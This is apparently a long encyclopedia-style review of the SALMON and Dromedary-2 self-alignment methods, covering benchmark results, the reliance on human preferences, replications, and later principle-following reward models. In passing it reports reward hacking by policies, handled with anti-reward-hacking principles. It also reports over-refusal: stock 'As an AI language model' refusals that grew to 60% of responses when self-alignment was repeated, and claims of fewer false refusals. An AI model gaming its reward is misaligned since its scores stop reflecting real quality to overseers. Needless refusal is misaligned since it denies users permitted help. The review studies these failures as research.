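Sun and colleagues call the three extra principles markedly effective during training, but they do not report how often the policy praised itself before and after adding them. A person also had to read the outputs and notice each habit before writing a principle against it. This is far less work than repeatedly collecting new human comparisons, as RLHF does. The advantage over Constitutional AI is smaller, because a language model can do the relabelling there. Lambert estimates that an AI comparison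 costs less than a cent, so relabelling all 182,831 pairs would cost under $2,000, plus the cost of retraining the reward model. Bai and colleagues had already suggested updating the reward model automatically with new AI labels as the policy changes.

### How good Dromedary-2 was

Sun and colleagues compared Dromedary-2 mainly with LLaMA-2-Chat-70b, which Meta had built from the same base model with RLHF. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the answers, Dromedary-2 scored 7.37 and LLaMA-2-Chat scored 6.88. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, Dromedary-2 won 88.32% of the comparisons and LLaMA-2-Chat won 92.66%. The abstract's claim that Dromedary-2 significantly surpasses LLaMA-2-Chat on various benchmarks is true of MT-Bench and several tests of reasoning, coding and truthfulness, but not of AlpacaEval, which is reported in an appendix.

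SELF-ALIGN alone brought the model to 6.91 on MT-Bench, about level with LLaMA-2-Chat. Reinforcement learning added 0.46 and raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative from 75% to 84%. Sun and colleagues still saw the model invent facts and make reasoning errors, which they thought might come from the limits of the reward model.

Some of the MT-Bench gain may come from length. For general questions, the reward included a bonus of 5 times the response's length in tokens divided by 1,024, so a 600-token answer earned 1.95 more than a 200-token answer. If the reward model's scores are on the usual Bradley–Terry scale, this equals the gap between two responses when people prefer one 88% of the time. For reasoning questions the multiplier was −2, which favoured short answers. The principle that responses should be concise, one of the 10 used for labelling, is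 also missing from the list for reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues added the bonus because their AI labeller sometimes failed to recognise the more helpful response, and because users and RLHF-trained assistants tend to prefer longer responses. GPT-4, which judged both chat benchmarks, is such an assistant. Longer answers can be more useful, but Sun and colleagues report no run without the bonus, no length-adjusted scores and no human evaluation, which they left for future work, so it is unclear how much of the 0.46 reflects better answers.

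The evidence that principles can steer the policy is also weak. In a separate run, Sun and colleagues skipped SELF-ALIGN and trained base LLaMA-2-70b directly with harmlessness principles. Its harmlessness score on the HHH evaluation rose from 0.91 to 0.93, a difference of about one question, and stayed below LLaMA-2-Chat's 0.95. Its helpfulness score fell from 0.90 to 0.86. Sun and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2-Chat's developers had put more effort into safety, perhaps with specially written red-team prompts, whereas this run used ordinary user prompts.

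The SALMON paper also reports training LLaMA-2-Chat further with helpfulness principles alone, and it describes the method as proven to reduce false refusals. Its evidence is a rise on MT-Bench from 6.88 to 6.95, but MT-Bench does not count refusals, so the claim remains untested.

### Whether SALMON fully replaces human feedback

Sun and colleagues ask whether RLAIF can fully replace RLHF for aligning a language model from scratch, and call their answer a "definitive confirmation". Their table of human supervision lists six demonstrations and no preference annotations for Dromedary-2, compared with 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preference annotations for LLaMA-2-Chat.

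Before training its reward model on AI labels, SALMON pre-trained it on 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 160,000 preferences from SHP. SALMON describes the SHP preferences as synthetic, but SHP stands for Stanford Human Preferences. According to Stanford's description of the dataset, each example pairs two comments that people wrote in reply to the same Reddit post. A rule labels the comment with the higher score from users' votes as preferred, provided that it was not posted first, since earlier comments get more views.

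The zero is defensible if the column counts only preferences that a developer collected for its own model. The figure for LLaMA-2-Chat covers Meta's new annotations and leaves out the public datasets that Meta also used. By that measure, SALMON saves a great deal of labelling, but its reward model was still trained on 320,000 human preferences, more than twice as many as Constitutional AI's reward model. HH-RLHF also includes human judgements of harm, which Constitutional AI was designed to avoid. Sun and colleagues criticise earlier RLAIF methods for inheriting a dependence on human preferences from a previous RLHF stage, but SALMON inherits it too, through its reward model.

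The pre-training appears to matter. Sun and colleagues say they included it to help the reward model generalise and prevent reward hacking. After pre-training alone, the model's accuracy was 71.8% on helpfulness and 70.3% on harmlessness. SALMON's own training, with the matching principles, raised these figures by less than a percentage point. The assistant that supplied the AI labels reached only 68.4% and 54.3% when asked directly. The AI labels mainly added the ability to change the scores with principles. But the accuracy test favours the pre-training, because its pairs come from the same Anthropic dataset as the pre-training data.

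Sun and colleagues took the last of the six demonstrations, a list of birthday party ideas, from FastChat, the software project behind Vicuna. The count of 31 principles adds SELF-ALIGN's 17 to the 14 for reinforcement learning. It appears to leave out the negated versions, the three principles against reward hacking, and the labelling principles that do not recur in the later list, but these omissions come to a few pages of text at most.

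The prompts are a much larger human contribution. The original SELF-ALIGN had a base model invent nearly all of its prompts. According to the project's README, reproduced on the *Dromedary* page of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Dromedary-2 replaced that stage with prompts from existing datasets. There were about 150,000 prompts, including 90,000 from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their conversations with ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues kept only the user's first message from each conversation, so Dromedary-2 did not learn from ChatGPT's answers. But real requests to a chatbot are probably closer to the benchmark questions than invented prompts are, and may have improved the scores.

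A direct test of the claim would be to train the reward model on SALMON's AI labels alone and repeat the reinforcement learning, but Sun and colleagues report no such run. Lee and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that AI choices can replace human ones, because their AI-labelled reward models used no human preferences and people judged the results. Those experiments covered three tasks and relied on an instruction-tuned labeller, so they do not show that the replacement works from scratch. Lee and colleagues also tried SHP and found that neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved results on it once they corrected for length.

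## Replications, criticism and influence on later work

Both methods reached major machine-learning conferences. Sun and colleagues presented SELF-ALIGN at NeurIPS 2023 as a spotlight poster, and SALMON followed at ICLR 2024.

In the May 2023 newsletter issue *Import AI 329*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called SELF-ALIGN quite similar to Constitutional AI, with some subtle differences. He took the two methods as evidence that language models had become good enough to write their own training data and improve by training on it. He also put Dromedary on a par with GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4, but warned that the tests were limited. This comparison was too generous, since GPT-4 had rated Dromedary's answers below ChatGPT's.

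### Rebuilding Dromedary-2 on a small scale

Sun and colleagues state in SALMON's abstract that they released the code and model weights. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that the release omitted the weights of the instructable reward model and the synthetic data used to train it. Other researchers could therefore test the finished assistant but not the reward model, which was the new part of SALMON.

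*Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, includes a small reproduction of Dromedary-2 as a baseline. The researchers gave LLaMA-2-7b the 16 principles and five exemplars, had it answer 7,500 of the Dromedary-2 prompts, and fine-tuned it on the answers. This covers SELF-ALIGN but not SALMON's reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model scored 2.89 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.91 for the 70-billion-parameter model at the same stage. The reproduction can't confirm or refute the original result because it used a tenth of the parameters and about a twentieth of the prompts.

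The study tested whether self-alignment can be repeated, with each fine-tuned model writing the training responses for the next. In the first attempt, the model went through three rounds of 2,500 prompts with the original five exemplars. By the end, 60.4% of its responses resembled "As an AI language model, I do not have the ability to", although only two of the five exemplars had that form. The original Dromedary already gave such responses because of its exemplars, and repeating the process made them much more common.

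The researchers then wrote 48 more varied exemplars, only five of them refusals, and drew four at random for each batch. The share of stock refusals after three rounds fell to 23.4%. They also sorted the prompts so that the model started with those it answered most confidently.

| Test | Five exemplars, one round | Pool of 48, one round | Pool of 48, five rounds, easy prompts first |
|---|---|---|---|
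| MT-Bench | 2.89 | 3.97 | 4.04 |
| AlpacaEval | 30.7% | 32.0% | 45.5% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 40.3% | 40.8% | 45.6% |
| HHH evaluation | 70.1% | 70.5% | 71.5% |

Better exemplars account for nearly all the improvement on MT-Bench, while the extra rounds account for most of the gains on AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. The whole gain on the HHH evaluation amounts to about three questions. ChatGPT drafted about half of the new exemplars and people revised them, so the improved version again depends on an assistant trained with human feedback.

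Performance rose for three to five rounds and then fell, with a faster decline on written answers than on multiple-choice tests. The researchers offer two explanations. First, a model trained on its own output gains no new information, so once it has learned all it can from the exemplars, further training can only erase some of its knowledge. Second, its predictions concentrate on a few likely tokens, which makes written answers shorter and less varied but does little harm when the task is to choose one of four letters. The researchers suggest monitoring the probability of the token that ends a response. In a seven-round run, this probability rose from 8.4% to 28.6% by the fifth round on a set of multiple-choice questions, where ending the response is never correct.

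### I-SHEEP and its Dromedary baseline

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *I-SHEEP*, also ran self-alignment in repeated rounds, but without principles. In each round, the current model wrote new prompts from a small seed set, answered them with no exemplars, and scored its own answers. The researchers discarded the low-scoring answers and fine-tuned the original base model on the rest. They tested this on Qwen-1.5 models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, generating 10,000 prompt-and-answer pairs a round.

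Larger models improved over more rounds of training. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, models with up to 14 billion parameters improved for two rounds, the 32-billion model for three and the 72-billion model for five. The table shows the largest model's scores, along with those of two versions trained only once.

| Training of Qwen-1.5 72B | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
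| Once, on unfiltered answers | 5.26 | 7.82 | 33.64 |
| Once, with 20,000 pairs | 7.18 | 7.87 | 39.37 |
| Round 1 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 35.67 |
| Round 3 | 10.51 | 7.97 | 41.22 |
| Round 4 | 11.22 | 5.45 | 42.14 |
| Round 5 | 11.83 | 5.62 | 44.55 |
| Round 6 | 11.60 | 5.75 | 42.33 |

Liang and colleagues report a 24% improvement on MT-Bench, from 6.43 to 7.97. But the model trained once on unfiltered answers scored 7.82, so most of that gain reflects an unusually low score in round 1. The gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval are more convincing. The MT-Bench score then fell sharply in round 4, mainly in the second turn, probably because the generated data contained only single-turn conversations.

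The abstract presents these gains as improvements over Dromedary, but its "Dromedary" baseline is round 1 of I-SHEEP, which has neither the 16 principles nor the exemplars, so the comparison does not test SELF-ALIGN. If Liang and colleagues had also run the actual SELF-ALIGN prompt on Qwen, they would have measured the combined effect of the principles and exemplars, which the original SELF-ALIGN paper did not measure.

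### Human evaluation and the choice of principles

The most obvious gap in the evidence for both Dromedary models is still human evaluation, because the follow-up studies also relied on automatic benchmarks, several of which used GPT models as judges.

Sun and colleagues also planned to test SELF-ALIGN with some of its 16 principles removed, but did not report the results, so it is unclear which principles matter. Other work suggests that a judge may not need many. Anthropic found that the number of principles made no significant difference to harmlessness in critique and revision. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), Llama2-Chat models of 13 and 70 billion parameters compared answers under a single principle such as "best for humanity". The judge first wrote its own answer and used it as a reference when criticising the others.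 The researchers report that reinforcement learning on these judgements gave the trained models a significant advantage on benchmarks.

This doesn't show that SELF-ALIGN could work with one principle. Llama2-Chat had already been trained with RLHF, so it had learned a good deal about what people prefer. A base model has had no such training, and several of SELF-ALIGN's principles specify behaviours that "best for humanity" does not mention.

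Another objection is that the researchers wrote the principles themselves. Sun and colleagues called their list exploratory and invited ethicists and the wider research community to help refine it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes handwritten constitutions in general as limited in scope, potentially biased and inflexible. SALMON addresses the inflexibility by letting developers change the principles during training, but it does not settle who should choose them.

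### Does AI feedback need a stronger judge?

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether the reinforcement learning in RLAIF is worth the effort. Many open-source assistants had been trained first on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then on comparisons made by GPT-4. The second step improved them, but this might have been only because GPT-4 was a stronger model than GPT-3.5.

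Sharma and colleagues trained several base models on the same set of prompts to separate the effect of the fine-tuning answers from that of the AI comparisons. When GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for fine-tuning, training on GPT-4's comparisons usually raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, without any comparisons, did as well or better. When GPT-4 wrote the answers, its comparisons added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

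A simulation illustrates one possible reason. A student choosing among 100 actions usually picks ones around the 40th percentile of quality, while a teacher's choices are around the 80th. Comparing pairs of the student's choices moves it towards the better ones, but good actions rarely appear in those pairs, so copying the teacher works better.

In SALMON, the same model writes the responses and judges them, with no stronger model to copy. Sharma and colleagues tested only GPT-4 and Claude as judges, so their experiments do not directly cover this arrangement. If the gains from AI feedback come from a judge that is better than the teacher, SALMON's reinforcement learning should have added little, but it raised the MT-Bench score by 0.46.

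One explanation is that a model can judge better than it writes. In support, Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback improved on supervised fine-tuning even when the labeller was the same checkpoint as the starting policy. SALMON's gain could also have come from the human preferences used to pre-train its reward model or from the bonus for length. SALMON's own results are therefore poor evidence that a model can improve by judging itself, although the criticism does not refute SALMON.

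### Later reward models that read principles

Three reward models from 2025 use written principles, and RewardAnything has the clearest link to SALMON. Yu and colleagues credit SALMON with introducing instructable reward models but object that it never systematically tested whether its reward model could follow unfamiliar principles. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trace the use of principles to Constitutional AI. In *RLBFF*, a study from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do not discuss SALMON among related work. They describe theirs as the first scalar reward model (one that directly outputs a number) to follow principles chosen by the user, although SALMON's had done so two years earlier.

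| Reward model | Source of the principles | Source of the training labels | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMON | Written by the researchers | The model's own comparisons, after pre-training on human preferences | A score |
| RewardAnything | 200 written by the researchers | Consensus of four language models | Reasoning, scores and a ranking |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Written by the reward model for each prompt | Datasets that identify the better response | A written critique and scores from 1 to 10 |
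| RLBFF | 1,414 extracted from human feedback | Yes-or-no verdicts in that feedback | A score, with or without reasoning first |

To build RewardAnything, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 150 of their principles and kept the other 50 for a new benchmark, RABench. The model ranked pairs of responses correctly 81.9% of the time under these unfamiliar principles, compared with 71.3% before training and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. They also tested the use promised for SALMON by training an assistant, with a single new principle and 2,000 prompts, to refuse harmful requests gently and offer alternatives. The assistant gave more constructive refusals and mistakenly refused slightly fewer safe requests.

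Yu and colleagues also trained the reward model with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, an approach they liken to SALMON, and accuracy fell to 62.3%. This result is not a test of SALMON, which their approach only loosely resembles, because their fine-tuned model learned to copy written evaluations, while SALMON's learned to give the preferred response a higher score.

RewardAnything did less well when others tested it. Yu and colleagues reported 86.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct response to a subtly wrong one. Wang and colleagues give 83.1%, below a competing model's 83.9%. They credit another group, THU-KEG, with discovering that the 86.4% came from the wrong averaging formula. On JudgeBench, another test of correctness, RewardAnything chose the right response 77.1% of the time when that response came first and 65.1% when it came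 second. It chose correctly in both orders only 62.6% of the time.

In their work on DeepSeek's generalist reward model, Liu and colleagues first tested whether principles help a model judge responses. They had GPT-4o write principles for each question and kept those that led it to the correct judgement.

| Judge and test | No principles | Principles written by the judge | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
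| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Principles that a judge model wrote for itself made almost no difference, except for Gemma on Chat Hard. Filtered principles helped in every case, but the filter used the correct answers, which a developer would not have for new questions. Even with this filtering, GPT-4o gained less than two points.

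Liu and colleagues therefore trained Gemma-2-27B to write better principles, rewarding it when the scores based on them ranked the right response first. The resulting model, DeepSeek-GRM, averaged 69.9 across four benchmarks, compared with 67.5 for a version trained without principles. DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same responses several times under different principles and add up the scores. With 32 judgements, and a second model to discard the poor ones, its average rose to 72.8, above GPT-4o's 71.3. In SALMON the developer chooses the principles that the reward model applies, whereas DeepSeek-GRM generates its own. Liu and colleagues left using it to train an assistant for later work.

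For RLBFF, Wang and colleagues took their principles from comments that more than 7,000 people wrote on pairs of responses. A language model extracted each point as a principle with a verdict, such as "code readability: no", and quoted the passage that supported it. The researchers kept only points on which all the annotators of a response broadly agreed. This method partly answers the objection that researchers write the principles themselves, but it needs far more human writing than SALMON does.

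The reward model learns to say whether response $y$ to prompt $x$ satisfies principle $c$, and its score is

$$r(x,y,c) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,c) - \log P(\text{No} \mid x,y,c)$$

A probability of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" gives a score of about 2.2, and equal probabilities give zero. The scalar version scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5% and 68.9% for a conventional reward model trained on similar data. Part of this advantage came from choosing a suitable principle for each category of question. With "accuracy of information" as the only principle, its scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%.

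Wang and colleagues also built PrincipleBench, a benchmark in which people judged which of two responses satisfied a given principle. The scalar model scored 91.6%, but the conventional one, which could not take the principle as input, scored 89.5%. A generally better response evidently tends to satisfy most of these principles, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a reward model follows instructions. SALMON's negated principles would be a harder test, because they can change which response is correct.

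Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a version of their reward model that reasons before scoring. The model's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult open-ended requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the conventional reward model raised it to 47.5. Sun and colleagues never made such a comparison for SALMON. Wang and colleagues' comparison still does not isolate the effect of the principles, because the conventional reward model did not reason before scoring.

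### Related methods at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and score them itself. They trained the model on pairs made of the best and worst answers, then used the improved model to judge the next round. As in SALMON, the same model writes and judges the answers. But SALMON trains a separate reward model on the judgements, while in self-rewarding training the judge changes along with the assistant. Self-rewarding training also starts with human-written examples of answers and evaluations.

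OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in December 2024, combines a step like SELF-ALIGN's with one like SALMON's. As in SELF-ALIGN, a model answers prompts that include a set of rules, here OpenAI's safety rules, and is then fine-tuned on its answers with the rules removed from the prompts. SELF-ALIGN also deletes the model's "internal thoughts", but deliberative alignment keeps the reasoning about the rules so that the model learns to recall and apply them before it answers. During reinforcement learning, the judge model that supplies the reward is also given the rules, as SALMON's reward model is. Unlike SELF-ALIGN, the method starts with a model that OpenAI has already trained to be helpful. The resemblance alone does not show that OpenAI took the idea from either paper.

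Anthropic still trains its models with a written constitution. The version it published in January 2026 is a long document that replaces the earlier list of separate principles and explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to write several kinds of training data, including material that teaches the constitution, responses that follow it and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic traces this practice to Constitutional AI, but the constitution now has a wider role than in 2022, when the principles covered only harmlessness and the model being trained did not have to learn them.
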